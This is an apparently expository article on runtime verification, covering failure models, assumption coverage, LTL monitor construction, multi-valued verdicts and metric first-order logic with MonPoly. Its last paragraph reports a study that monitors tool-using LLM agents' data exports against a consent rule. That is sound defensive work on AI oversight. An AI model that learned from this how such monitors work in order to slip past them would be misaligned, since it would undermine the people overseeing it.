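# Runtime verification for systems that cannot be fully controlled

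## What it means for a system to fail uncontrolled

Runtime verification checks a computer system while it is running. A program called the monitor follows the system step by step and compares its behavior with a precise statement of what the system should do. The name dates from a 2001 workshop, and some of the early work, at NASA's Ames Research Center, dealt with software for spacecraft and rovers. Engineers use the technique when they cannot determine in advance how a system will behave, either because its parts may break in unforeseen ways or because the people and programs in it are free to act as they like.

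Suppose several software agents unload trucks at a warehouse loading dock. Each agent should collect a parcel from the truck and leave it on a free shelf. The dock is a multi-agent system, meaning that it consists of several programs that interact but make their own decisions. It can fail in several ways. An agent might stop in the aisle and not restart, or freeze for a minute before continuing. A parcel might reach its shelf an hour late, or arrive on time but on the wrong shelf.

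### Four kinds of failure

Ancona, Briola and Mascardi (2015), in *Protocols with Exceptions, Timeouts, and Handlers*, from whom the dock example comes, work with four classes of failure:

- In a crash failure, a component stops producing output.
- In an omission failure, it stops for a while and later resumes.
- In a timing failure, it produces output outside the time allowed.
- In an arbitrary failure, which the literature also calls Byzantine, it may produce any output at any time.

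The arbitrary class contains the other three, since a component that may do anything may also do nothing.

The list is much older than 2015. Ancona and colleagues took it from Faci, Guessoum and Marin's *DimaX*, a 2006 description of a platform that keeps multi-agent systems running when machines break down. The DimaX paper credits the book of Delta-4, a European project of 1986 to 1991 on fault-tolerant computing for factories and businesses. Two failure models came through the same sources. Under the fail-silent model, a faulty component can only stop producing output. Under the fail-uncontrolled model, a component may fail in any way, including by taking wrong actions at any time. In the Delta-4 book, Powell's *Fail-Silent Hardware for Distributed Systems* (1991) states that a single fail-silent machine either works according to its specification or stops working.

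Researchers have chosen opposite models from the same list. Faci and colleagues chose the fail-silent model. So did Marin, Bertier and Sens in *DARX*, their paper on the replication software underneath DimaX, where they note that their failure model does not yet include Byzantine behaviour. Ancona and colleagues chose the fail-uncontrolled model. An agent that is sometimes late but never wrong is not fail-silent, so a designer limited to these models has to treat it as fail-uncontrolled.

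### A failure model is an assumption

A failure model is the designer's assumption about what can go wrong, and it can be mistaken. An agent that everyone took to be fail-silent may one day misread a label and carry on working. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell allow for this in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, where they define a system as fail-silent if its failures are "to an acceptable extent" halting failures only. They also point out that engineers choose methods of detection and repair to fit the assumed faults, so a mistake in the assumption affects everything based on it.

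David Powell, who edited the Delta-4 book, proposed in 1992 to put a number on the trust that such an assumption deserves. The number is its *assumption coverage*, the probability that the assumption holds in the real system. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, writes the relation roughly as follows, where $X$ is the assumption:

$$\Pr(\text{property holds in reality}) = \Pr(\text{property holds} \mid X) \times \Pr(X \text{ holds in reality}) + \varepsilon$$

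The term $\varepsilon$ accounts for cases where the assumption fails but the system behaves properly by luck. A proof that the design is correct under $X$ can raise the first factor to 1. It doesn't change the second factor, coverage, which therefore limits how dependable the system can be.

Coverage never falls as an assumption becomes more permissive, because if $X$ implies $Y$, then $Y$ is true at least as often as $X$. The safest assumption a designer can adopt is that components may fail in any way. It rules out no behaviour, so no failure can violate it and its coverage is 1.

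Tolerating uncontrolled failures also requires more hardware. A common defence against failure is to run several copies of a component on different machines. According to Powell's 1991 chapter, surviving $K$ failed copies takes $K+1$ copies if they are fail-silent and $3K+1$ if they are fail-uncontrolled, so surviving two failures takes three copies or seven. When failures are silent, any answer that arrives is correct, so one working copy is enough. When a copy can send wrong answers, the healthy copies have to outvote it. They must first agree on what each copy sent, because a faulty one may send different values to different neighbours. Powell's talk describes GUARDS, a late-1990s architecture for railways, spacecraft and nuclear propulsion. It uses four units against arbitrary failures, three if the messages carry authentication codes, and two if self-checking hardware justifies the assumption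 that units only crash.

More copies also mean more components that can fail, so the permissive assumption does not always give the more dependable system. Powell gives an example in which a component fails once in five years on average and a mission lasts ten hours. If every failure is a crash, two copies have a failure probability of about 5 in 100 million. Four copies built to tolerate one arbitrary failure have a probability of about 3 in 10 million, six times as high. But if one failure in a hundred is not a crash, the pair's failure probability rises to about 5 in a million, about fifteen times that of the four copies. The two designs are equally dependable when roughly one failure in 1,750 is not a crash.

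It is hard to know what fraction of faults a system tolerates without deliberately causing some. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) reports such tests on Delta-4, a project that had put its fail-silent requirement on a special network controller in each machine. The experimenters forced pins on the chips of one controller to 0 or 1 and watched whether the rest of a four-machine network kept communicating correctly. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each. With an early version of the controller and its software, the network tolerated 85.02% of the faults, and the other 15% disconnected at least one healthy machine. After a redesign that duplicated the controller's circuits, together with newer communication software, the network tolerated 99.55% of the faults, all but 18 of 4,019.

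These percentages measure whether the network coped, not exactly whether the controller fell silent, and faults forced onto pins are not a sample of natural ones. Still, about one fault in seven in the early controller disturbed healthy machines, even though it already had circuits meant to make it fail silently. Even the redesigned version's rate, about one in 220, would be worse than the break-even point in Powell's example, if the comparison is fair.

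A designer who allows for arbitrary failures still assumes that no more than $K$ components fail. Lomeli, Giridharan and colleagues (2026) object to this fixed limit in consensus protocols, the procedures by which a group of machines agrees on a common result. They argue that it oversimplifies the real world and causes designers to miss chances to save cost or gain speed. They would replace the limit with probabilities of failure.

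### People and agents who follow no protocol

The problems so far have come from components that don't do what they should. On the dock, the agents are expected to follow a protocol, which is a set of event sequences, but some settings have no protocol.

Ambient intelligence is computing built into a home, hospital or other place to sense what people do and respond. One early system, ACHE, observed a building's occupants and learned their preferences to save energy and make the occupants more comfortable. Nobody told the occupants in what order to enter the rooms or switch on the lights. Ancona and colleagues treat this as normal for ambient systems, where people and agents act as they wish.

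Failure is therefore much harder to define. For Avižienis and colleagues, a system fails when the service it delivers departs from correct service, so identifying a failure requires a definition of correct service. An agent that leaves a parcel in the aisle has broken the dock's protocol, but a concert-goer who stands in the aisle has broken no rule, even if a few hundred others doing the same would be dangerous. A designer can still describe particular situations that call for a response, such as a hall that is both crowded and hot, and allow everything else. Ancona and colleagues use monitoring agents, which they call controllers, to recognise these situations.

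Both problems can occur in the same building. A hall full of people who follow no protocol may also have a thermometer that fails arbitrarily, and the monitoring agent has to rely on its readings.

### Checking the run instead of the model

Model checking is the classical way to gain confidence in a system before using it. An engineer builds a mathematical model of the system, states a property, and has a program determine whether the property holds in every possible execution of the model. When this works, the result covers executions that have never happened. But it requires a useful model. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) distinguishes three cases by how much can be learned from the model.

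In a white-box system, the model accurately reflects the implementation. A dock whose agents all run known code on known machines comes close to this, and model checking suits it well.

Modellers deliberately leave some behaviour of a grey-box system open. For example, the model might let a worker walk to any shelf because nobody knows which one the worker will choose. Such a model can include executions that never occur in reality, and Bollig warns that a verdict reached in advance may mislead. A property may fail in the model only because of a run that the real dock could not produce.

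A black-box system has no reliable model, and people can only observe it. An example is an agent from another company whose code nobody at the warehouse has seen.

A fail-uncontrolled agent is hard to verify even for an engineer who has its source code. Once the agent has failed, an accurate model must allow it to do anything at any moment. In a warehouse, for example, a model checker will correctly report that a parcel may end up anywhere, which the operators already know. They need to find out whether the parcel has gone astray today, and that requires observing the actual run.

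Runtime verification addresses that question. It needs much less knowledge of the system than analysis in advance does, but it also covers much less. It examines only the current execution, so it can find a fault only in a run where the fault shows. Bollig presents the two techniques as complements. Engineers often use analysis in advance to construct a monitor and establish that its verdicts are right.

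### Copying agents or comparing them with a protocol

Ancona and colleagues found two broad approaches in earlier work on fault-tolerant multi-agent systems: copying the agents, and specifying the protocol and handling departures from it.

DimaX is a clear example of replication, which means keeping copies of agents on different machines. Each server regularly sends the others a short message to show that it is running. If the messages stop for longer than a set time, the other servers flag a suspected crash, and copies on other machines replace that server's agents. In active replication, all copies process every message, which makes recovery fast but takes a lot of computation. In passive replication, one copy does the work and periodically sends its state to the others, one of which takes over from the last saved state if the first fails. Much of the appeal of replication is that it requires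 no knowledge of what the agents are for.

Replication of this sort deals with crashes. Faci and colleagues define an agent's failure as an abnormal end caused by something underneath it: a bug in the operating system, a crashed host or a lost network connection. Omission and timing failures are hard to distinguish from crashes, because a server whose messages are late looks the same as one that has crashed. Faci and colleagues adjust the waiting time to the state of the network to reduce such mistakes. Powell explains in a talk that they cannot be eliminated, because without a guaranteed limit on how long messages and reactions take, an observer cannot tell a stopped process from a very slow one.

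Replacing silent agents does not help when a parcel is on the wrong shelf, because the agent that put it there is not silent. Voting among $3K+1$ copies can overrule a wrong answer, but only if the copies do not all go wrong together, and an error in the program is present in every copy. Avižienis and colleagues therefore hold that identical copies are unsuitable against design faults that recur reliably, and that copies need separate designs to handle such faults. They trace the idea to an 1834 article on Babbage's calculating engine, in which Dionysius Lardner recommended having separate computers make the same computation, preferably by different methods.

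Comparing behaviour with an explicit protocol needs no copies. It does need someone to state what correct behaviour is, and a few terms make it possible to do so exactly. An *event* is one observed happening, such as a movement or the collection of a parcel. A *trace* is the sequence of events that a run produces. Ancona and colleagues give this one for the dock:

1. A truck arrives.
2. Agent a1 moves to the truck.
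3. Agent a1 collects parcel p1.
4. Agent a4 drops parcel p1.

A *property* is a precise statement that each possible trace either satisfies or violates. Here, the property requires whoever collects a parcel to then move to a free shelf and drop it there. The *monitor* reads events as they occur and reports a *verdict*. At the fourth event the verdict is "violated", because a1 had the parcel and a4 put it down. The trace also lacks the move to the shelf, so it would have violated the property even if a1 had dropped the parcel. The monitor skips events that have no bearing on the property. For example, Ancona and colleagues count a trace as correct even though it includes one agent snoring, another tap-dancing and a truck drinking a beer.

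A monitor with a protocol can in principle detect all four classes of failure. An arbitrary failure shows up as an event that the protocol does not allow at that point. If the protocol sets deadlines, crashes, omissions and late actions show up as expected events that have not occurred in time. Replication at least replaces a failed agent with a working one, whereas a monitor that only reports a violation does not fix it. Ancona and colleagues therefore add sentinels, which are monitoring agents that also run code to handle violations. Their method also assumes that the designer has foreseen every agent that may join and every type of event that matters, which is difficult in an open system.

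A violation also does not always show which component is at fault. In *The Fault Detection Problem*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov proved that when signed messages are the only evidence machines have of each other's faults, only two classes of fault are detectable in general: a machine sends a message that a correct one would not send, or it fails to send one that a correct machine would. In their example, two machines each send a number between 1 and 10 to an adder, which passes the sum to an observer. If the observer receives 23, at least one of the three is faulty, but the number alone does not show which. On the dock, the verdict is the same whether a4 took a parcel that belonged to a1 or a scanner misread which agent put it down.

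Suppose the trace had ended after the third event, with a1 holding the parcel. The property has not been violated, and the job is not finished, so the monitor can only report "not yet known". If a1 has crashed and the property sets no deadline, that verdict will never change.

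## How a monitor reaches a verdict on an unfinished run

The monitor cannot yet reach a verdict on a1 and its parcel because the property concerns the whole run, and the monitor has observed only the beginning. The run may never end, since trucks keep arriving at the dock. To reach a sound verdict, the monitor therefore needs a language for expressing properties of endless runs and a rule for evaluating them from the beginning of a run alone.

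### Linear temporal logic

The standard language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It treats a trace as an infinite sequence of steps $a_0, a_1, a_2, \ldots$. Each step is the set of basic statements true at that moment, such as "the door opens". A formula combines basic statements with "not", "or" and a few operators that describe order in time.

| Formula | In words | Holds at step $i$ if |
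|---|---|---|
| $p$ | $p$ now | $p$ is in $a_i$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | not $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ does not hold at step $i$ |
| $\varphi \lor \psi$ | $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | at least one of them holds at step $i$ |
| $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ | next $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at step $i+1$ |
| $\varphi \,\mathsf{U}\, \psi$ | $\varphi$ until $\psi$ | $\psi$ holds at some step $k \geq i$, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ to $k-1$ |
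| $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ | eventually $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some step $k \geq i$ |
| $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ | always $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at every step $k \geq i$ |

$\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ abbreviates $\mathit{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ abbreviates $\neg\mathsf{F}\,\neg\varphi$. "And" ($\land$) and "implies" ($\rightarrow$) are also abbreviations. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

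Take a rule for a locked building: the door does not open until someone enters a code. In LTL this is

$$\neg\mathit{open} \;\mathsf{U}\; \mathit{code}$$

The formula may be slightly stricter than the English sentence. LTL's "until" requires its right-hand side to happen eventually, so an infinite run in which nobody enters the code violates the formula even if the door never opens. A designer who wants to allow such a run can add "or the door never opens", which gives $(\neg\mathit{open} \,\mathsf{U}\, \mathit{code}) \lor \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{open}$.

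### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define the verdict by considering every way in which the run could continue. They first proposed the idea in 2006. If $u$ is the finite trace so far and $uw$ is that trace followed by an infinite continuation $w$, then

$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{satisfied} & \text{if } uw \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ for every } w \\ \text{violated} & \text{if } uw \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ for no } w \\ \text{not yet known} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

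Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi named the two cases in which the beginning of a run settles the verdict. A *good prefix* guarantees that the run will satisfy the property, and a *bad prefix* rules that out. Both definitions cover every possible continuation, so once the monitor detects either kind of prefix, its verdict cannot change and it can stop.

"Every continuation" includes ones that no sensible system would produce. The definition therefore suits components that fail uncontrolled, because it assumes nothing about what they will do next. If the designer has a model of the system, the monitor can consider only the continuations that the model allows, and may reach a verdict sooner. Bollig gives the example of a system that at some point produces either a recovery signal or an error, and then never produces either again. A monitor with this model can report, on seeing the recovery signal,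 that no error will ever occur. Without the model, it could never reach that verdict. But the early verdict can be wrong if the system does something the model rules out, which is the coverage problem that Powell described.

Under this definition, the verdict on an "or" cannot always be computed from the verdicts on its two halves. Before the first event, "the light is on at some point, or it is off at some point" is already certain, although each half alone is not yet known. The halves of "the door opens at some point, or the alarm sounds at some point" are also not yet known, but here neither is the whole. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, avoid this problem by attaching sets of traces to each formula instead of verdicts. One set contains the traces, finite or infinite, that settle the formula as true, and another contains those that settle it as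 false. These sets can be built from those of the formula's parts, and the proofs are machine-checked.

### From a formula to a monitor

Nobody can try out infinitely many continuations after each event. Bauer and colleagues do the work before the run starts, by translating the formula into a small machine with finitely many states. The translation uses *Büchi automata*. Such an automaton reads an infinite trace and moves from state to state, sometimes with a choice of moves. It accepts the trace if some sequence of moves passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The construction goes as follows:

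1. Write down the formula $\varphi$ and its negation $\neg\varphi$.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton, one that accepts the traces satisfying $\varphi$ and one that accepts the traces violating it.
3. In each automaton, find the states from which it could still accept some infinite trace. A standard search for loops does this in time proportional to the automaton's size.
4. Treat these as the accepting states of an automaton on finite traces. The automaton for $\varphi$ now accepts exactly those beginnings that could still turn into a satisfying run, and the one for $\neg\varphi$ those that could still turn into a violating run.
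5. Remove the choices by making each automaton deterministic. Each state of the new automaton stands for the set of states that the old one could be in.
6. Run the two side by side and label each pair of states. If the automaton for $\varphi$ rejects, the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for $\neg\varphi$ rejects, it is "satisfied". If both accept, it is "not yet known". Then merge states that behave identically.

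Bauer and colleagues prove that the resulting monitor gives the verdict required by the definition on every finite trace, so it reports a violation at the first event that makes one unavoidable. No deterministic machine with fewer states can do the same.

Step 2 can make the automaton exponentially larger than the formula, and step 5 can cause a second exponential increase. For a formula of length $n$, the monitor may have on the order of $2^{2^n}$ states, and Kupferman and Vardi showed that such growth is unavoidable for some formulas. The designer builds the monitor once, before the run. During the run, the monitor looks up its current state and the new event in a table and moves to the next state. The work per event doesn't depend on how long the run has lasted, and the monitor doesn't have to store the trace.

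If the table would be too large, the monitor can skip step 5 and track the set of states each automaton could be in. This avoids the second exponential increase, but the monitor must then update two sets for each event instead of looking up one entry.

The worst case seems to be rare in practice. Bauer and colleagues tested the construction on a public collection of specifications from real projects, which contained 97 usable LTL formulas. For 54 of them they obtained monitors that can reach a final verdict, with about as many states as the formula has symbols. These were mostly short formulas following common patterns, so the result says little about long ones. (The other 43 produced monitors with a single state and the permanent verdict "not yet known", for a reason explained below.)

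Systems with several agents can be harder to monitor. When two agents act independently, a designer may want a verdict that doesn't depend on which of their events the monitor sees first. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) extends the construction to a logic whose verdicts have this property, but the monitor's size can then grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

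### The door and the code

For the door formula the construction yields two automata with two states each. Combining them gives four states, and merging leaves three:

| State | Verdict | Someone enters a code | The door opens without a code | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | not yet known | go to Cleared | go to Breached | stay |
| Cleared | satisfied | stay | stay | stay |
| Breached | violated | stay | stay | stay |

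If someone enters a code and the door opens in the same step, the first event column applies, because "until" restricts the door only in the steps before the code.

Suppose a person walks up, enters a code and opens the door. The monitor starts in Waiting and stays there when the person walks up. Entering the code moves it to Cleared, where the verdict is "satisfied", and opening the door changes neither the state nor the verdict. In terms of step 6 of the construction, the automaton for $\neg\varphi$ can no longer accept once the code is entered.

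Now suppose the person walks up, opens the door and then enters a code. Opening the door moves the monitor to Breached, and it stays there even after the person enters the code. Both traces contain the same three events, so the opposite verdicts come entirely from their order.

The table also shows a weakness in the formula. Once the monitor is in Cleared, the door may open any number of times that night without another code. If the owner wanted a code before each opening, the property is wrong, and the monitor will not report the extra openings as violations.

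### Rewriting the formula instead

Another way to monitor a formula needs no automaton. After each event, the monitor replaces the formula with a new one that states what the rest of the run must satisfy. Researchers call this formula progression or rewriting. The rule for "until" comes directly from its meaning: $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ holds now if $\psi$ holds now, or if $\varphi$ holds now and $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ holds from the next step. For the door, this gives

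$$\neg\mathit{open}\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{code} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{cases} \mathit{true} \lor (\ldots) = \mathit{true} & \text{after a code} \\ \mathit{false} \lor (\mathit{false} \land \ldots) = \mathit{false} & \text{after an opening without a code} \\ \mathit{false} \lor (\mathit{true} \land (\neg\mathit{open}\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{code})) = \neg\mathit{open}\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{code} & \text{after anything else} \end{cases}$$

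The three results correspond to the three states in the table. In *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification*, Roşu and Havelund describe a compact implementation that grew out of a monitoring project at NASA Ames. The implementation needs almost no preparation, but the formula can grow exponentially even if the monitor simplifies it after each event.

Simplification matters for correctness as well as speed. Take a property that requires a lamp to be both on and off two steps from now. No run can satisfy it, so the correct verdict is "violated" from the start. Roşu and Havelund point out that simple rewriting finds the contradiction only after two more events. Amjad and colleagues prove that rewriting gives exactly the three-valued verdicts if the monitor recognises every formula that is always true or always false, however it is written. But *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring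 LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) notes that exact evaluation is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm does it in time that grows only polynomially with the input. The semantics in that paper can be evaluated in polynomial time but cannot recognise such tautologies and contradictions. For most properties that people write, the late verdict is probably a small loss, since few designers write contradictory requirements.

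### Safety, liveness and monitorability

For some properties, a monitor can reach only one of the two final verdicts, and for others it can reach neither. Properties are usually classified by what a finite trace can prove about them.

- A *safety* property says that something bad never happens. Every run that violates it has a bad prefix, so a monitor can detect every violation.
- A *co-safety* property says that something good happens within finite time. Every run that satisfies it has a good prefix, so a monitor can confirm every success.
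- A *liveness* property is one that no finite trace can rule out. Whatever has happened so far, some continuation satisfies it.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. The door formula splits into "the door never opens before someone enters a code", which is safety, and "someone eventually enters a code", which is liveness. If the door opens early, it violates the safety part, and the monitor detects the violation. If no one ever enters a code and the door stays shut, only the liveness part fails, and the monitor remains in Waiting.

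A property is *monitorable*, in the sense of Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, if after every finite trace some finite continuation would still lead to a final verdict. Bauer and colleagues call a beginning from which no final verdict is reachable an *ugly* prefix, so a monitorable property is one without ugly prefixes. Bollig classifies several small formulas:

| Formula | In words | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable |
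|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{G}\,p$ | $p$ always holds | yes | no | yes |
| $\mathsf{F}\,p$ | $p$ holds at some point | no | yes | yes |
| $p\,\mathsf{U}\,r$ | $p$ holds until $r$ | no | yes | yes |
| $\mathsf{F}\,p \lor \mathsf{G}\,r$ | $p$ holds at some point, or $r$ always holds | no | no | yes |
| $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,p$ | $p$ holds again and again, forever | no | no | no |
| $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,p$ | from some point on, $p$ always holds | no | no | no |

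The fourth formula is a counterexample to the belief, which Bauer and colleagues describe as popular, that monitoring works only for safety properties. It also shows that monitorability guarantees only that a final verdict stays possible, not that the monitor will reach one. For example, $p$ could mean "a technician visits" and $r$ could mean "the light is green". If nobody ever visits, the run satisfies the property if the light stays green forever and violates it if the light turns red. In both cases the monitor reports "not yet known" forever, because a later visit could always settle the verdict.

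### Requests that may never get an answer

"Every request eventually gets an answer" is one of the most natural things to ask of a system. In LTL it is

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\mathit{request} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{answer})$$

No finite trace can settle whether every request is eventually answered. After any beginning $u$, however long, an answer may follow with no further requests, which satisfies the property, or a request may follow that is never answered, which violates it. The verdict is therefore always "not yet known", and the construction produces a monitor with one state that no event can change. This happened with 43 of the 97 formulas that Bauer and colleagues tested.

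The argument assumes that the run can go on forever. If a run is known to end, an unanswered request at the end is a failure. Roşu and Havelund relied on this when testing the control software of K9, a NASA planetary rover. The tests checked properties such as "whenever an action starts, it eventually succeeds", and the monitor treated the last state of the test as if it repeated forever. In *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2014) make a similar assumption for business processes, where each case is eventually closed. This lets them build monitors without Büchi automata. The dock has no such closing event.

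A deadline helps even if the run never ends. Bollig defines "$\varphi$ within $D$ steps" as an abbreviation, $\mathsf{F}^{\leq D}\varphi = \varphi \lor \mathsf{X}\varphi \lor \mathsf{X}\mathsf{X}\varphi \lor \cdots$, which stops after $D$ uses of "next". The property becomes

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\mathit{request} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}^{\leq D}\,\mathit{answer})$$

With $D = 3$, a request followed by three steps without an answer is a bad prefix, since nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The new property is a safety property, and its monitor is small. If one answer serves all waiting requests, the monitor needs only $D + 2$ states to count the steps since the oldest request.

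The monitor still can't report "satisfied", because the next request might go unanswered. The designer also has to choose the deadline $D$, and an answer on the fourth step now counts as a violation although the original property allowed it. $D$ counts events, not seconds, so if agent a1 crashes while holding the parcel, the monitor will detect this only if other events keep arriving. A real-time deadline needs a logic with clocks.

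### Presuming and giving up

If a designer wants to keep the original property, the monitor can at least give a more informative verdict than "not yet known". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart did this with a four-valued logic called RV-LTL, described in *Comparing LTL Semantics for Runtime Verification* (2010). "Satisfied" and "violated" keep their meanings, and "not yet known" splits into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated". The monitor chooses between these by checking whether the trace would satisfy the property if it stopped at this point. For the request property, the verdict is "presumably violated" while a request is waiting and "presumably satisfied" once all requests have answers, so an operator can use it as a status indicator. In 2014, De Giacomo and colleagues called RV-LTL monitors the de facto standard.

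A disadvantage of presumptive verdicts is that they are not permanent. In a busy system the verdict may change with every message, and "presumably violated" does not distinguish a request that arrived a moment ago from one that has waited all day.

Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider raise the more serious objection that a run can violate a property even though the verdict is "presumably satisfied" after every event. Suppose the property requires one of two servers to eventually become the leader for good, but they take turns forever. At every point one server is leading and would count as the permanent leader if the run stopped there, so the verdict is always favourable even though the run violates the property. They propose replacing the presumptive verdicts with truth values suited to the type of property. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) uses the labels "currently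 true" and "currently false", which seem better because the monitor has no evidence about the future.

*Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes a monitor that keeps the three verdicts and adds a fourth, "give up", for when it can no longer reach a final verdict. Once the ordinary monitor is built, a program checks each "not yet known" state for a path to "satisfied" or "violated" and relabels the state "give up" if there is none. The check takes time roughly quadratic in the number of states when each state has few outgoing transitions, but the number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

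One example is a simulated rover that inspects tanks in a nuclear facility. The property requires radiation to stay low until the rover measures a high or medium level. After a high reading, the rover must eventually go to a decontamination zone. After a medium reading, it must inspect the tanks again and again, forever. The medium case has the form $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,p$, so the property as a whole is not monitorable, and a designer following the usual rule would discard it.

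The partial monitor can still reach a verdict on some runs. After a high reading, it waits and reports "satisfied" when the rover sets off for decontamination. If the low readings end with anything other than a high or medium reading, it reports "violated". After a medium reading, it stops without reaching either verdict, which frees memory and computing power for the rover's other tasks. Final verdicts are permanent, as in the three-valued logic.

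The designer loses all information about the tanks once radiation is medium. RV-LTL would still give verdicts at that point, but they would not be very helpful. A trace that stops now satisfies "inspect again and again" only if its last event is an inspection, so the verdict would be "presumably satisfied" at each inspection and "presumably violated" in between.

If the property is that the rover keeps returning to a particular tank, the partial monitor stops checking before the rover has moved. Ferrando and Cardoso accept that in such a simple case it is better to write a different property that a monitor can check, even if it is less general. For example, the property could require at least one inspection in every 500 steps, if someone can justify choosing that number.

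## Specifying deadlines, data and measurements

The 500 steps in the rover's inspection rule may take a minute or a day, because LTL describes only the order of events. It cannot limit the time between two events, link events that concern the same person, or calculate with sensor readings. A hospital needs all three, because its nurses may give a patient a dose only if a doctor approved that dose for that patient within the past 24 hours, and its medicine storage room must stay below 30 degrees.

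### Time limits

Metric temporal logic, which Ron Koymans proposed in 1990, attaches a time interval to the operators of LTL. Each step $i$ of the trace now has a time stamp $\tau_i$. Time stamps never decrease, although several steps may share one. With a limit of one minute, the request property becomes

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\mathit{request} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}_{[0,60\text{s}]}\,\mathit{answer})$$

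The operator $\mathsf{F}_{[0,60\text{s}]}$ requires an answer at some step $j \geq i$ with $\tau_j - \tau_i$ between 0 and 60 seconds, no matter how many other events happen in that minute.

Many rules look back instead of forward, so the logic also has operators for the past:

- $\varphi\,\mathsf{S}_I\,\psi$ ("since") holds at step $i$ if $\psi$ held at some step $j \leq i$ with $\tau_i - \tau_j$ in the interval $I$, and $\varphi$ has held at every step after $j$ up to and including $i$.
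- $\mathsf{O}_I\,\varphi$ ("once") holds at step $i$ if $\varphi$ held at some step $j \leq i$ with $\tau_i - \tau_j$ in $I$.

A monitor can evaluate a rule about the past immediately, because everything the rule mentions has already happened. It may have to wait to evaluate a rule about the future, and a missed deadline does not itself produce an event. *Hybrid Hierarchical Runtime Verification for Edge-IoT Security* (2026) points out that MonPoly and VeriMon, two widely used monitors, detect a missing event only when a later event arrives. A designer can work around this by sending the monitor a time-stamped tick every few seconds. RTLola, a monitor for sensor data, does not need these ticks because it can evaluate its rules at fixed times.

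### Linking events about the same patient

In LTL, "a nurse gives a dose" is a single statement that is true or false at each step. A designer could write a separate formula for each patient and dose, but 200 patients and 50 possible doses would take 10,000 formulas, and nobody knows who next week's patients will be. *Metric first-order temporal logic* (MFOTL) lets events carry data and formulas contain variables. The dosing rule is then a single formula:

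$$\mathsf{G}\;\forall p.\,\forall d.\;\Big(\mathit{give}(p,d)\;\rightarrow\;\mathsf{O}_{[0,24\text{h}]}\;\exists r.\;\mathit{approve}(r,p,d)\Big)$$

The event $\mathit{give}(p,d)$ means that a nurse gives dose $d$ to patient $p$, and $\mathit{approve}(r,p,d)$ means that doctor $r$ approves dose $d$ for patient $p$. The formula means that at every step, for every patient $p$ and every dose $d$, if a nurse gives $d$ to $p$, then some doctor $r$ approved $d$ for $p$ within the past 24 hours. Because $p$ and $d$ appear on both sides of the arrow, the two events must concern the same patient and the same dose. Approval from any doctor is enough, because $r$ appears only on the right.

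Like the door formula, this one permits more than its author may want, because one approval covers any number of doses for 24 hours. A stricter version could use "since" to require that nobody has given the dose after the latest approval.

Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, describe how MonPoly checks such formulas. They have worked on the tool and its relatives for more than a decade. MonPoly looks for violations, so it evaluates the negated rule at every step:

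$$\mathit{give}(p,d)\;\land\;\neg\,\mathsf{O}_{[0,24\text{h}]}\;\exists r.\;\mathit{approve}(r,p,d)$$

It outputs every pair $(p,d)$ that makes this true, so the hospital learns which patient received which unapproved dose, not only that someone broke the rule.

### What the monitor stores and when it can delete it

For the dosing rule, the monitor needs one table. Each row contains a patient, a dose and the time of the latest approval for that combination. The procedure below adapts a worked example from Basin and colleagues. At each step, the monitor does the following:

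1. Delete every row whose approval is more than 24 hours old.
2. Add a row for each new approval, replacing any older row for the same patient and dose.
3. Look up each dose that a nurse gives at this step, and report a violation if the table has no row for it.

| Time | Event | Rows afterwards | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 08:00 | doctor approves 5 mg for Ana | Ana 5 mg (Mon 08:00) | none |
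| Mon 09:00 | doctor approves 10 mg for Ben | Ana 5 mg (Mon 08:00), Ben 10 mg (Mon 09:00) | none |
| Mon 20:00 | nurse gives Ana 5 mg | unchanged | none |
| Tue 07:00 | doctor approves 10 mg for Ben | Ana 5 mg (Mon 08:00), Ben 10 mg (Tue 07:00) | none |
| Tue 10:00 | nurse gives Ana 5 mg | Ben 10 mg (Tue 07:00) | Ana, 5 mg |
| Tue 10:30 | nurse gives Ben 10 mg | unchanged | none |
| Tue 11:00 | nurse gives Ben 20 mg | unchanged | Ben, 20 mg |

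The monitor can delete a row after 24 hours because that approval can no longer justify any dose. It can overwrite Ben's Monday approval because Tuesday's expires later. It never stores the doctor's name, since an approval from any doctor counts. It also never stores the doses that nurses have given, since the rule doesn't depend on past doses.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran MonPoly on a rule of the same form, in which consent to export data lasts 24 hours. They used a short log written by hand. MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and reported a violation for one 48 hours after consent. It then allowed another export ten hours after a new consent.

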